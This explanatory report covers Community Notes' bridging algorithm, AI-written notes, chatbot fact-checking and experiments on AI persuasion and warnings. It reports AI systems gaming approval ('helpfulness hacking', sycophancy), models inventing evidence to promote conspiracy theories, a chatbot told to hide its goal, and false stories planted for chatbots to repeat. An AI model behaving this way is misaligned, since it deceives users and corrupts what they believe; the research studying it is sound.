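Community Notes on X began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who have usually disagreed in past ratings rate it helpful. Researchers call this approach bridging-based ranking.

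### How the algorithm finds agreement

The algorithm counts a helpful rating as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. It models each rating with a formula:

predicted rating = μ + user intercept + note intercept + (user factor × note factor)

- μ is a baseline that is the same for every rating.
- The user intercept measures how generous a rater is. Someone who calls nearly everything helpful has a high one, so her approval does little for any particular note.
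- The user factor is the rater's position on the main divide among raters, and the note factor shows which side the note appeals to. If a rater at −0.5 reads a note at −0.4, the product is +0.2 and the predicted rating rises. For a rater at +0.5 it falls by the same amount.
- The note intercept is the helpfulness that the other terms can't explain.

The algorithm chooses the values that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings, without being given labels for who is on the left or the right. The viewpoints it finds are therefore whatever best explains the differences in how people rate notes, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out. On X, the main divide is political. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, note that negative factors correspond to left-leaning rating patterns and positive ones to right-leaning.

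The calculation also penalises large values, with a weight of 0.15 on intercepts and only 0.03 on factors, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). If one side likes a note and the other doesn't, the factors account for most of the one-sided support because they are penalised less, and the note intercept stays low.

X shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.40 and marks it "not helpful" if the intercept is −0.08 or less. Notes in between need more ratings. Wojcik and colleagues set these thresholds in *Birdwatch* (2022), and X still used them in 2026, although it has added other checks around the core formula.

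The table compares two notes, each rated by 80 people on the left and 20 on the right. It simplifies the arithmetic by giving raters on the left a factor of −1 and those on the right +1, setting μ to 0.3 and the user intercepts to zero, and ignoring the penalties.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the left | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Helpful ratings from the right | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
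| Average rating | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Note factor | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

For Note A, the formula has to predict 1 for the left and 0 for the right. An intercept of 0.2 and a factor of −0.5 do this exactly, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. For Note B, it has to predict 0.8 for both sides, so the factor is zero and the intercept is 0.5. A majority vote would approve both notes by 80 to 20. If another 720 people on the left rated Note A helpful, its average rating would rise to 0.98, but its intercept would still be 0.2.

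The penalties also pull the intercept towards zero when a note has few ratings. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X can show it.

According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses only one factor per person to avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones. The algorithm can therefore account for only one divide at a time. For example, the left and the right in one country might both accept a note about a border dispute that nearly everyone in the neighbouring country rejects. If few people in the neighbouring country rated the note, the algorithm could still treat it as widely accepted.

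### What a note does to a post

Posts with notes differ from other posts in ways that affect how they spread. For example, they may be more popular or more obviously false. Slaughter and colleagues accounted for this with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of similar posts without notes that estimates how the noted posts would have spread without them. Reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, according to the summary in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Views fell as well. A separate study by Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 62%.

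In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), Chuai and colleagues also examined whether people deleted their posts. They compared posts whose notes scored just above 0.40, the threshold for X to show a note, with posts whose notes scored just below it. The two groups should otherwise be nearly alike, so a sudden jump in deletions at the threshold is probably an effect of the note. The odds of deletion were 103% higher when X showed the note. For example, if 10% of posts just below the threshold were deleted, about 18% of those just above it would be.

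People don't seem to learn much from having their posts corrected (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, 2026). The studies of sharing don't show what readers believed. Someone may decide not to repost a video accusing a candidate of taking a bribe because the note would embarrass her, but still believe the accusation.

### Most notes appear late or never

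By January 2025 volunteers had written 1.85 million notes. X had rated 7.9% of them helpful and 4.0% not helpful, and the other 88.1% had no verdict. Some of these had too few ratings, while others had plenty of support but only from one side. The share of human-written notes that succeed has hardly improved since. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of the seven months to March 2026, found that X showed 8.9% of them.

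Among notes that got a verdict, the median time to get one was about six hours, and one in ten took nearly two days. This doesn't include the time it took someone to see the post and write the note. The table shows how much the delay matters if a note cuts later reposts by 46%.

| Share of reposts made before the note appears | Reduction in total reposts |
|---|---|
| 25% | 35% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 75% | 12% |
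| 90% | 5% |

A false video released on the eve of an election could do most of its damage before the note arrives.

The number of volunteers who write at least one note a month fell by 8.4% in 2025, according to Indicator, although it grew in Japan. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that people propose notes for hard-to-check claims as often as for easy ones, but that these notes get fewer ratings and X is less likely to show them. False claims are therefore more likely to go uncorrected when they are hard to check. The missing ratings were mostly "helpful" ones, which suggests that raters skipped these notes rather than rejecting them.

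### When AI writes the notes

AI can research and write a note in minutes. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed that both AI systems and people submit notes to the same pool, but that only people rate them. Three of the nine authors worked at X, which opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025.

Li and colleagues also suggested training the AI writer on the ratings. A second model would predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft, and the system would calculate the note intercept from these predictions. Training would then reward the AI writer for notes with high predicted intercepts, meaning notes predicted to appeal to both sides.

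AI-written notes soon became common. In an early count reported by Columbia Journalism Review, eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of the notes visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to Indicator. By September, X was showing 86% more notes a day than a year earlier, human and AI notes combined.

AI notes also do better in the R Street Institute study, where X showed 18.0% of them, about twice the share for human notes, but much of that lead may come from the choice of posts. People can write about any post, while AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, which may be easier to write a successful note for. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. X showed 18.0% of the human notes and 13.1% of the AI's.

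Li and Bakker's AI writer had its own disadvantage: it had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so where both had written a note, the human one usually came first. The median AI note got 22 ratings, against 51 for the median human note, and having fewer ratings lowers the intercept. The researchers therefore also compared 108,169 individual ratings from 42,521 people. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all preferred the AI notes on average, by about 10 points on a 100-point scale among centrists and by less on the right. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The difference is real but small, and both averages are well below the threshold.

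Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need a note. It accounted for 51% of the "not helpful" ratings, compared with 42% for human notes. In one case an AI correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke.

AI has greatly increased the supply of notes, and the extra notes also need people to rate them. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of notes rose by 59% while ratings per note fell by 35%, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026). These figures imply that total ratings grew by only about 3%.

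SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes, built the largest AI writer, the Community Writer, to save raters' time, and has published its code. The program discards drafts that its models predict will fail, and withdraws notes if the first few ratings are poor. In June 2026 it produced 52% of the notes that X showed while using 22% of the ratings, according to Miller and colleagues, who work for SpaceXAI.

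Half of the visible corrections therefore came from one program, which the platform's operator built on versions of its Grok model. People still decide which notes appear, but they can choose only among the notes submitted. On 42% of the posts that got a helpful note, only an AI had proposed one. If Grok consistently failed to flag one kind of falsehood, raters would never see the notes it didn't write.

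### Approval and accuracy

Li and colleagues warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI trained to win good ratings learns to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. The Community Writer is at risk of this because SpaceXAI trained one of its two models on what people had previously found helpful. Other developers' chatbots have become sycophantic after similar training on users' approval. Raters may not catch the errors. People in the British persuasion experiments could hardly tell when the AI's claims were inaccurate, although raters have more time than people in a live conversation and can open the links.

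The Community Writer has some protection against mistakes. For posts with pictures or video, for example, a model compares the post with screenshots of the sources that the note cites. But Miller and colleagues judge the writer's success by ratings, speed and views, not by how many of its notes are true. R Street, Li and Bakker also relied on ratings. To find out whether ratings are becoming a less reliable guide to accuracy, researchers could give independent fact-checkers a random sample of the notes that X has shown, without telling them which ones an AI wrote, and repeat the test every few months.

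The same doubt applies to human notes, since people who disagree about politics can share a false belief. They can also disagree about something true, and then the correct note may never appear. Contributors also have a reason to avoid unpopular truths. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of how the system works in different languages, reports that their standing as writers rises when others rate their notes helpful and falls when others reject them.

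The best evidence on accuracy is reassuring but narrow. Allen and colleagues examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. Vaccines are divisive, but note writers can cite a large body of published research on them, which they are less able to do for a video posted that morning.

Li and colleagues defend the system by arguing that large parts of the public don't trust professional fact-checkers, and that people will accept a correction more readily if a varied group of users has approved it. This matters because even a true correction achieves little if half its readers dismiss it. Drolsbach and colleagues found that people trusted community notes more than simple warnings that a post was misleading. However, they attributed this to the explanation in the note, which a professional could also write. A better test would show people identical notes and vary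 only whether fact-checkers or users from opposing sides had approved them.

Bridging seems a reasonable way to choose which corrections to display, as long as nobody treats the displayed notes as a complete list of falsehoods. X shows only 5.7% of the notes people write about politics, so a false political post will usually have no note under it, and voters can infer almost nothing about a post's accuracy from a missing note.

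### Dependence on professional fact-checkers

Meta stopped using outside fact-checkers in the United States in 2025 and introduced its own community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, with the same kind of core algorithm as X's. TikTok has a similar feature called Footnotes, and YouTube has tested one. Most of the evidence still comes from X, which publishes its code and ratings. The results may not carry over to a platform where nearly all the raters lean the same way, because few notes there could collect enough ratings from the other side. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes extending notes to the whole internet.

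Replacing fact-checkers with notes may weaken the notes, because volunteers use fact-checkers' work. Borenstein and colleagues found that notes on misleading claims that had already been documented were twice as likely to cite fact-checking sources. Zhao and Naaman found that volunteers are faster than professionals but tend to build on the professionals' work when a false claim is common. AI note writers also depend on professionals' work, and their most-cited sources include Reuters, Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact. Someone still has to phone the election office or find the original footage. If platforms stop paying for that work and nobody else does, note writers will have less to cite, and AI writers could end up citing one another.

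### Coordinated ratings

An operator with many accounts could try to imitate agreement between opposing sides, since numbers alone aren't enough to get a note shown. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) calculated from past data that a small coordinated group could push up to 10.7% of lower-scoring notes over the threshold. X has since added defences against this. The calculation left out X's safeguards beyond the core formula, so the share on the live system may have been lower. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes, and X's open data lets outsiders look for further weaknesses. Requiring a personhood credential from each rater would also make such an attack more expensive.

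## AI tools that check claims and trace evidence

The voter can ask an AI system about the video at once instead of waiting hours for a note that may never appear. Such a system can be an epistemic tool, one that helps people find out what is true or how far to trust a source. Researchers have mostly tested a more forceful version, a chatbot that argues against a belief someone already holds.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

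In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, read each description and tried to change the person's mind over three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes. A control group discussed something unrelated with the same model. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

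In the first experiment, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 16.8 points more on a 0 to 100 scale among people who had the debunking conversation than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. In the first experiment, 27% of those who had the debunking conversation came to doubt the theory, compared with 2% of the control group. Belief among those who had the conversation had not detectably recovered two months later, whereas most of the effect on political opinions in other experiments faded. This may be because people keep hearing new arguments about a policy but seldom hear a new defence of a particular conspiracy theory.

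The researchers have since corrected the analysis behind those figures. In 2026 the journal Science warned, in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, that the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September Costello and colleagues released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, and the overall reduction is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

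Later studies suggest that chatbots reduce conspiracy beliefs mainly through the facts they present. In *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, beliefs still weakened under most changes to the conversation. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found a reduction even when people thought they were talking to a human. In a study published by ADL, an organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, 112 participants discussed the "Great Replacement" theory, but only one specific claim about it came from more than 20 of them. A chatbot may therefore do better than a leaflet, which can't answer so many different reasons for believing the same theory.

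Facts are scarce just after a shocking event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments run within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points compared with the control group, while a list of the known facts lowered it by about 1. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking questions.

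The evidence for lasting protection was mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, participants in the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. In the Kirk experiment, debunking had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church, although general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower.

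### Talking people into conspiracy theories

In all these experiments, the researchers chose which side the AI took. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, in which the AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Nearly all the theories were false. The table shows how far belief moved on the same 0–100 scale.

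| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

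OpenAI's safeguards on the standard GPT-4o made little difference. In the first experiment, people who heard the case for the theory also rated the AI's arguments stronger, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. The last three models were allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, was also allowed to, but it argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

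### Whether truth has an advantage

The averages in the first two rows show no advantage for truth, but Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did find one among people who changed their minds a great deal. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

Corrections also worked. One participant's belief that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o argued for it, then fell to 10 after a second conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, people ended up about 6 points less convinced than before they talked to any AI. But the researchers told them that the first AI had misled them, and the correction followed immediately, whereas few people who are misled at home are told so or corrected that quickly.

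The case against the theory did better when people thought about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against the theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it from Claude or Grok raised that share by about 9 points, though that rise could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they repeat than what they believe, but nobody in the experiment posted anything for real.

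Telling GPT-4o to be accurate gave truth its clearest advantage. This worked partly because GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect, because it could mislead people with true statements that left out context. A tool that only checks whether each statement is true would miss these omissions.

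These experiments never had two AI systems compete for the same person. If both sides used standard GPT-4o and their effects added up, the result would depend on how many people each side reached. If promoters of a theory talked to 30% of a town and debunkers to 10%, average belief would rise by about 2.3 points (0.3 × 11.9 − 0.1 × 12.9). Debunkers would need to reach enough people as well as argue well, and a developer can give accurate claims an advantage only in models that it controls.

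### Fact-checks on request

People ask chatbots to check claims. On X, anyone can tag the chatbot Grok under a post, and "is this true?" was the most common message it received in its first six months there, according to Indicator. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI tool, between February and September 2025.

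Grok is far quicker than the volunteers who write Community Notes. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about and found that the median reply took 59 seconds. No one had written a Community Note on 84% of these posts. Only 968 posts displayed a note, and just 55 of those notes appeared before the first question to Grok. Grok can also say that a post is true, so it may tell the voter if the video is genuine. Volunteers wrote notes vouching for 1,557 of the posts, but under its rules X never displays notes of that kind.

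Fast fact-checks help only if they are accurate. *@Grok Is This True?* compared ratings of 100 posts by Grok's and Perplexity's public bots with those of human fact-checkers. Grok's bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so neither bot could reasonably have scored close to 100%. On a larger set of posts, one bot rated a claim true and the other rated it false 13.6% of the time. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks changed what people believed, so a wrong verdict can do harm.

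Breaking news is harder to check because there is little reliable material to search. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok's answers in the first days of the war. Grok had trouble with fake images and even with facts that others had already confirmed, according to Arab News' *Grok shows ‘flaws’ in fact-checking Israel-Iran war*. During the fighting between India and Pakistan the month before, users who asked chatbots to verify claims encountered more falsehoods (The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025)).

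Most of these results are for models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Companies also dispute how outsiders test their models. When the British charity Full Fact reported errors by several chatbots, OpenAI objected that the charity had used the API instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app, and Google said the Gemini models tested were out of date. But Renault and colleagues found that Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often through the API than through its public bot, so API tests don't always make a product look worse.

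Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which researchers asked 15 models to predict the ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had given to more than 6,000 claims. The models struggled, but curated evidence helped. Someone still has to gather that evidence and judge its quality.

### Checking without being asked

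A voter who asks about a video already has some doubts. Forethought, a research organisation, has sketched tools that would help readers before they think to ask. One would extend context notes to any web page. AI would write the notes, and a second system would predict whether readers with different views would find each one helpful. A note could then appear at once, and readers' actual reactions could correct the prediction later, but the first readers would see a note that no person had approved. Forethought guesses that this would cost 1 to 10 cents for a short post, which is cheap if thousands of people read it.

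Another tool would underline misleading rhetoric, such as a selective quotation, a loaded word or a citation that doesn't support the sentence it follows. This could catch some of the true but misleading arguments that GPT-4o used. But people agree less about what is misleading than about what is false, and constant underlining would be tiresome. A good first version might help writers fix a draft before anyone else reads it.

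Forethought also proposes software that would compile track records for public figures. It would collect a politician's past statements, sort them into facts, predictions and promises, and check each against primary sources or later events. A reader could then see, for example, that someone is reliable about taxes but often wrong about crime. Speakers could game their track records by making only safe statements or deleting old mistakes, so the software would also have to log deletions and reward interesting claims.

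### Tracing one claim to its source

The most ambitious of the sketches would trace any claim back to the evidence behind it. Suppose the voter reads an article which says that a building company paid the candidate $50,000. A tracing system could handle it as follows:

1. Split: the system breaks the article into single claims. It marks the payment as a factual claim that the article took from somewhere else, and "he has betrayed the city" as an opinion.
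2. Trace: it follows the article's link to a news site, which cites a blog, which cites an anonymous post. If a link is missing, the system estimates the likely source.
3. Score: it rates the reliability of each source in the chain and lowers the score for conflicts of interest or for sites that cite one another in a circle.
4. Store: it saves the chain in a public database, where anyone can object to a particular link.
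5. Show: the voter taps the sentence and sees a short summary, with the full chain underneath.

If four other news sites report the payment, the voter may think she has five sources. The chain would show that all five rely on one anonymous post. She still would not know whether the post is true, but she would know what to look for next, such as a bank record or a named witness.

Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to building this today, but warns that mistakes could accumulate when AI systems build on one another's output. If each of five steps were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all five would be right only 77% of the time (0.95^5). The public database would help because one person's correction would benefit every later reader.

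### What an hour of checked reading would cost

In December 2025, Forethought estimated that rhetoric highlighting would cost $1 or more per hour of reading, and possibly tens or hundreds of dollars with the most expensive models. The estimate assumes that someone reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each page, and that the software calls a language model five times per sentence, using 1,000 tokens each time. That comes to 3 million tokens per hour (30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000).

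Prices in 2026 still span much of that range. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February at $5 per million tokens that the model reads and $25 per million that it writes. At those rates the hour would cost between $15 and $75, depending on the mix of reading and writing. It would cost $1 only with a model priced at about 33 cents per million tokens. Models at that price are small and would probably miss more of the subtle problems.

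Checking a page once for all its readers costs far less per person than checking it separately for each. One page takes 100,000 tokens to check, which costs at most $2.50 with Opus 4.6, or a fortieth of a cent per reader if 10,000 people read it. Popular articles are therefore affordable to check now, but a private message has only one reader, so the cost can't be shared, and checking it means letting an AI system read it.

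### An assistant on the user's own device

Vitalik Buterin thinks this AI should belong to the reader. In 2025 he responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI systems become far more capable than people within a few years. Buterin objected that in the scenario the leading AI grows enormously stronger while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that a person wouldn't have to face a superhuman persuader alone if she had her own, only slightly less capable AI to analyse its messages. He wants her AI to run on her device and act in her interest, and he mentions a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone as an early example.

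If she runs the assistant locally, she doesn't have to send her messages to a company, and no company can suddenly change the assistant's instructions. But its developer may still have trained a bias into it, and the local model will usually be weaker than the one used to persuade her.

A weaker model can help if checking an argument is easier than inventing it. This is often true of plain lies. A clever persuader can invent a court case that sounds real, but a weaker model with access to court records can find that it doesn't exist. Checking is much harder when every statement is true and the persuader deceives by leaving things out, because the weaker model has to know the missing facts or where to look for them.

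The assistant also has to withstand a persuader's attempts to get around it. If it runs on an open model, anyone can download the same model, test thousands of versions of a message on it and send one that it doesn't flag. It would be harder to do this to millions of people at once if their assistants ran on different models or had private instructions. The assistant would also need evidence that the persuader couldn't tamper with. Finally, it would need to see the conversation, which is difficult if the persuasion happens in another company's app.

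A tool that warns of manipulation helps only if the user listens to it. If only a few of the messages she receives are manipulative, most of its warnings could be false alarms, as with detectors of fake videos. She would soon learn to ignore the tool or start to distrust her friends.

Speed is another problem. Three million tokens in an hour is more than 800 a second, and a laptop that managed 50 a second would need almost 17 hours to process them. The assistant would have to limit its checks to the messages that matter most. It could also shorten a large volume of text to its two or three main claims, which is simpler. In the British experiments, the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write at their length and pace. Nobody has tested whether summarizing an AI's text would make it less persuasive in the same way, but even a small model could write the summary.

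Buterin accepts that getting everyone to use such tools would be very hard in the short time that *AI 2027* allows. He argues that protecting key decision-makers, such as politicians, civil servants and some company staff, might be enough.

### Sources written for AI to find

An assistant that searches the web can repeat false claims that somebody has planted there. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain used his own website to publish a made-up ranking of technology reporters by how well they ate hot dogs, with himself in first place. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating it as fact, but Claude was not.

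This was easy because no other page discussed the subject. A fake claim about a famous senator has to compete with thousands of other pages, but one about a school board candidate, or about any event in its first few hours, may have no competition.

The pro-Kremlin Pravda network appears to be a large-scale attempt to plant false stories for chatbots to pick up. The Star reported that NewsGuard found ten leading chatbots prone to repeating falsehoods, some of them Russian. That alone doesn't show that planting works, since the chatbots could have picked up the same stories from social media or ordinary news sites. Claim tracing would help against copied articles by showing that hundreds of pages lead back to one source. It would help less against an operator who invented a different witness for each site.

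### Biased owners, rival tools and lost skills

The owner of a checking tool can also choose its answers. In 2025 Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and its developer, xAI, blamed an "unauthorized modification". Elon Musk, who owns the company, had made unfounded claims on the subject. According to Arab News, he also publicly attacked Grok for citing Media Matters, a liberal group he was suing. Users cannot easily tell whether a later change in Grok's sources was made because better evidence emerged or because Musk disliked the old sources.

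People who distrust the owner of one tool may choose another, and their choices may follow party lines. Renault and colleagues found that users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. When people knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response to it also depended on their party. If each side consults a different tool and the tools disagree, both sides can feel well informed but have no way to settle the argument.

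Forethought suggests that users could choose which sources a tool trusts on controversial subjects. That would make the tool more acceptable to people who distrust its maker, but two neighbours could then get opposite verdicts from the same tool. Showing both of them the original evidence and where their chosen sources disagree would at least give them something to discuss.

People who rely on a tool to check claims may get worse at checking claims themselves. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls this danger "epistemic dependency". To test whether showing the reasons for a verdict reduces it, researchers could give one group a tool that shows only verdicts and another group a version that also shows the reasons. After several months, they could take both versions away and test how well each group judges new claims.

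### Why trust may be harder to win than the tools are to build

Many useful tools could already be built with today's models, and Forethought thinks the main shortage is of people willing to build them. Building a good fact-checking tool currently takes editorial judgement, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. But as AI takes over more research and programming, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a strong tool quickly, and propagandists can buy computing power as easily as newspapers can. The difficult part will then be getting people to use tools that deserve their trust.

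Forethought is particularly worried about "trust lock-in". People adopt the tools they trust, and trust the tools that many others have adopted. If a mediocre or dishonest tool becomes popular first, it can steer users towards itself and away from its rivals. Waiting for a perfect tool wouldn't prevent this, because some other tool would win the early users. Forethought therefore favours releasing decent tools early and letting outsiders inspect how they work. Organisations that can't afford to build a tool could test other people's and publish the results.

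Such tests are straightforward for voting deadlines and forecasts, where everyone can eventually see the right answer, but much harder for questions like whether a politician's speech was misleading. On those questions, a tool trained on people's approval could learn to tell users what they want to hear, as some chatbots have, and the users might never notice.

Good test results alone won't attract users. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* points out that the challenge for a debunking chatbot is getting people to talk to it at all. Most people won't install a separate tool, so Forethought suggests building such tools into platforms and browsers, or giving them to journalists and other experts whose work reaches everyone else. Grok, which was already available under every post, received hundreds of thousands of fact-check requests even though its public bot agreed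 with professional fact-checkers only about half the time.

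## Warning people that an AI is trying to persuade them

A warning can appear in the same window as the conversation, so the voter doesn't have to install anything. Suppose she is chatting with a bot about a proposed housing law. A notice above the chat could say one of three things:

- "This is AI."
- "AI can be instructed to persuade people."
- "This AI has been instructed to persuade you to support the housing law."

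Someone who reads "This is AI" learns what she is talking to, but not why it chose the facts it gives her. The longer messages also give a motive, which they present as either possible or certain. They rely on persuasion knowledge, which the consumer researchers Friestad and Wright described in 1994 and which means a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and how. A shopper who knows that a salesman earns a commission may still listen to him, but she will wonder what he has left out.

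An adviser with orders to promote the law would mention only its advantages whether it was good or bad, so the voter can't treat his silence about drawbacks as evidence that there are none. The advantages he mentions may still be real, so she has reason to be less convinced, but not to ignore everything he says.

### Labels that people believed

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025, later published in PNAS Nexus), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested whether a plain AI label makes a message less persuasive. They had GPT-4o write messages in favour of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and showed one to each of 1,601 Americans. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing.

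Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but their rise in support differed by only 0.1 points from that of people who saw no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Only 31% of people who saw no label had guessed that AI wrote the message, so the label gave many readers new information. However, it described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some distrust.

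Some earlier experiments found that people rate writing lower when they are told AI wrote it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But people can call an argument weak and still be persuaded by it, so Gallegos and colleagues measured the change in opinion directly.

### Telling people about the motive

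*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an AI label with a full account of what the chatbot was trying to do. In July 2026, each of 1,500 British adults discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that used the facts-and-evidence instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The chatbot had no information about which notice each person had seen.

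| Notice | Rise in support for the policy |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, plus the chatbot's goal, method and instructions | 6.3 points |

The full notice named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its goal. Participants had to keep the notice on screen for at least ten seconds, and a shorter version stayed in view during the chat.

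The AI label probably failed because it told people what they already knew. Even without a label, 98% of participants knew they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% falsely remembered seeing a label. The full notice made people argue back more. Of those who saw it, 15.5% openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice. They didn't become significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages, so leaving early doesn't explain why they were less persuaded. The experiment can't show which part of the notice mattered most. Learning that a chatbot has instructions to hide its purpose might be enough to put people on guard.

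A less specific warning can also work. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The chatbots argued about housing or one of 15 other political questions, such as the minimum wage. A short general warning said that language models make mistakes, may emphasise one side and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", but not whether this chatbot would do so.

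Across both experiments, warnings cut the change in people's views by 48.1%, with a range of 36.8 to 59.5%. In the second experiment, a general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and a warning that included which side the chatbot would take reduced it by 3.5, with no detectable difference between the two. Trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly.

The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and the percentage makes its result look closer to the British one than it is. Orchinik and Rand found that the warnings reduced the shift by an average of 2.1 points, compared with 6.8 for the full notice in Britain. Without warnings, the chatbots in their paper also persuaded people less than those in the British study did.

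### Why a motive matters more than a label

Together, the experiments suggest that people discount an argument when they learn that the machine that wrote it may have taken a side, but not just because a machine wrote it. The general warning may have worked about as well as the specific one because people who have been warned can easily recognise a chatbot that argues for one side throughout a conversation.

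People can still be persuaded when they know the AI's aim. British participants who saw the full notice still shifted their views by 6.3 points, and voters in Lin and colleagues' election study also shifted theirs despite knowing what the AI was trying to do.

A warning may also weaken debunking less than it weakens political advocacy. In *Just the facts*, belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 9.1 points among people who knew the AI would try to change their minds, and by 10.9 points in the standard version. The experiment could reliably detect only large differences, but its analysis found at least a 97% probability that the warned group kept at least half the effect. Perhaps evidence against a factual claim remains convincing whatever the speaker's motive, while support for a policy depends more on what the speaker left out. The debunking and political advocacy experiments also used different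 models and notices, so this explanation needs a direct test.

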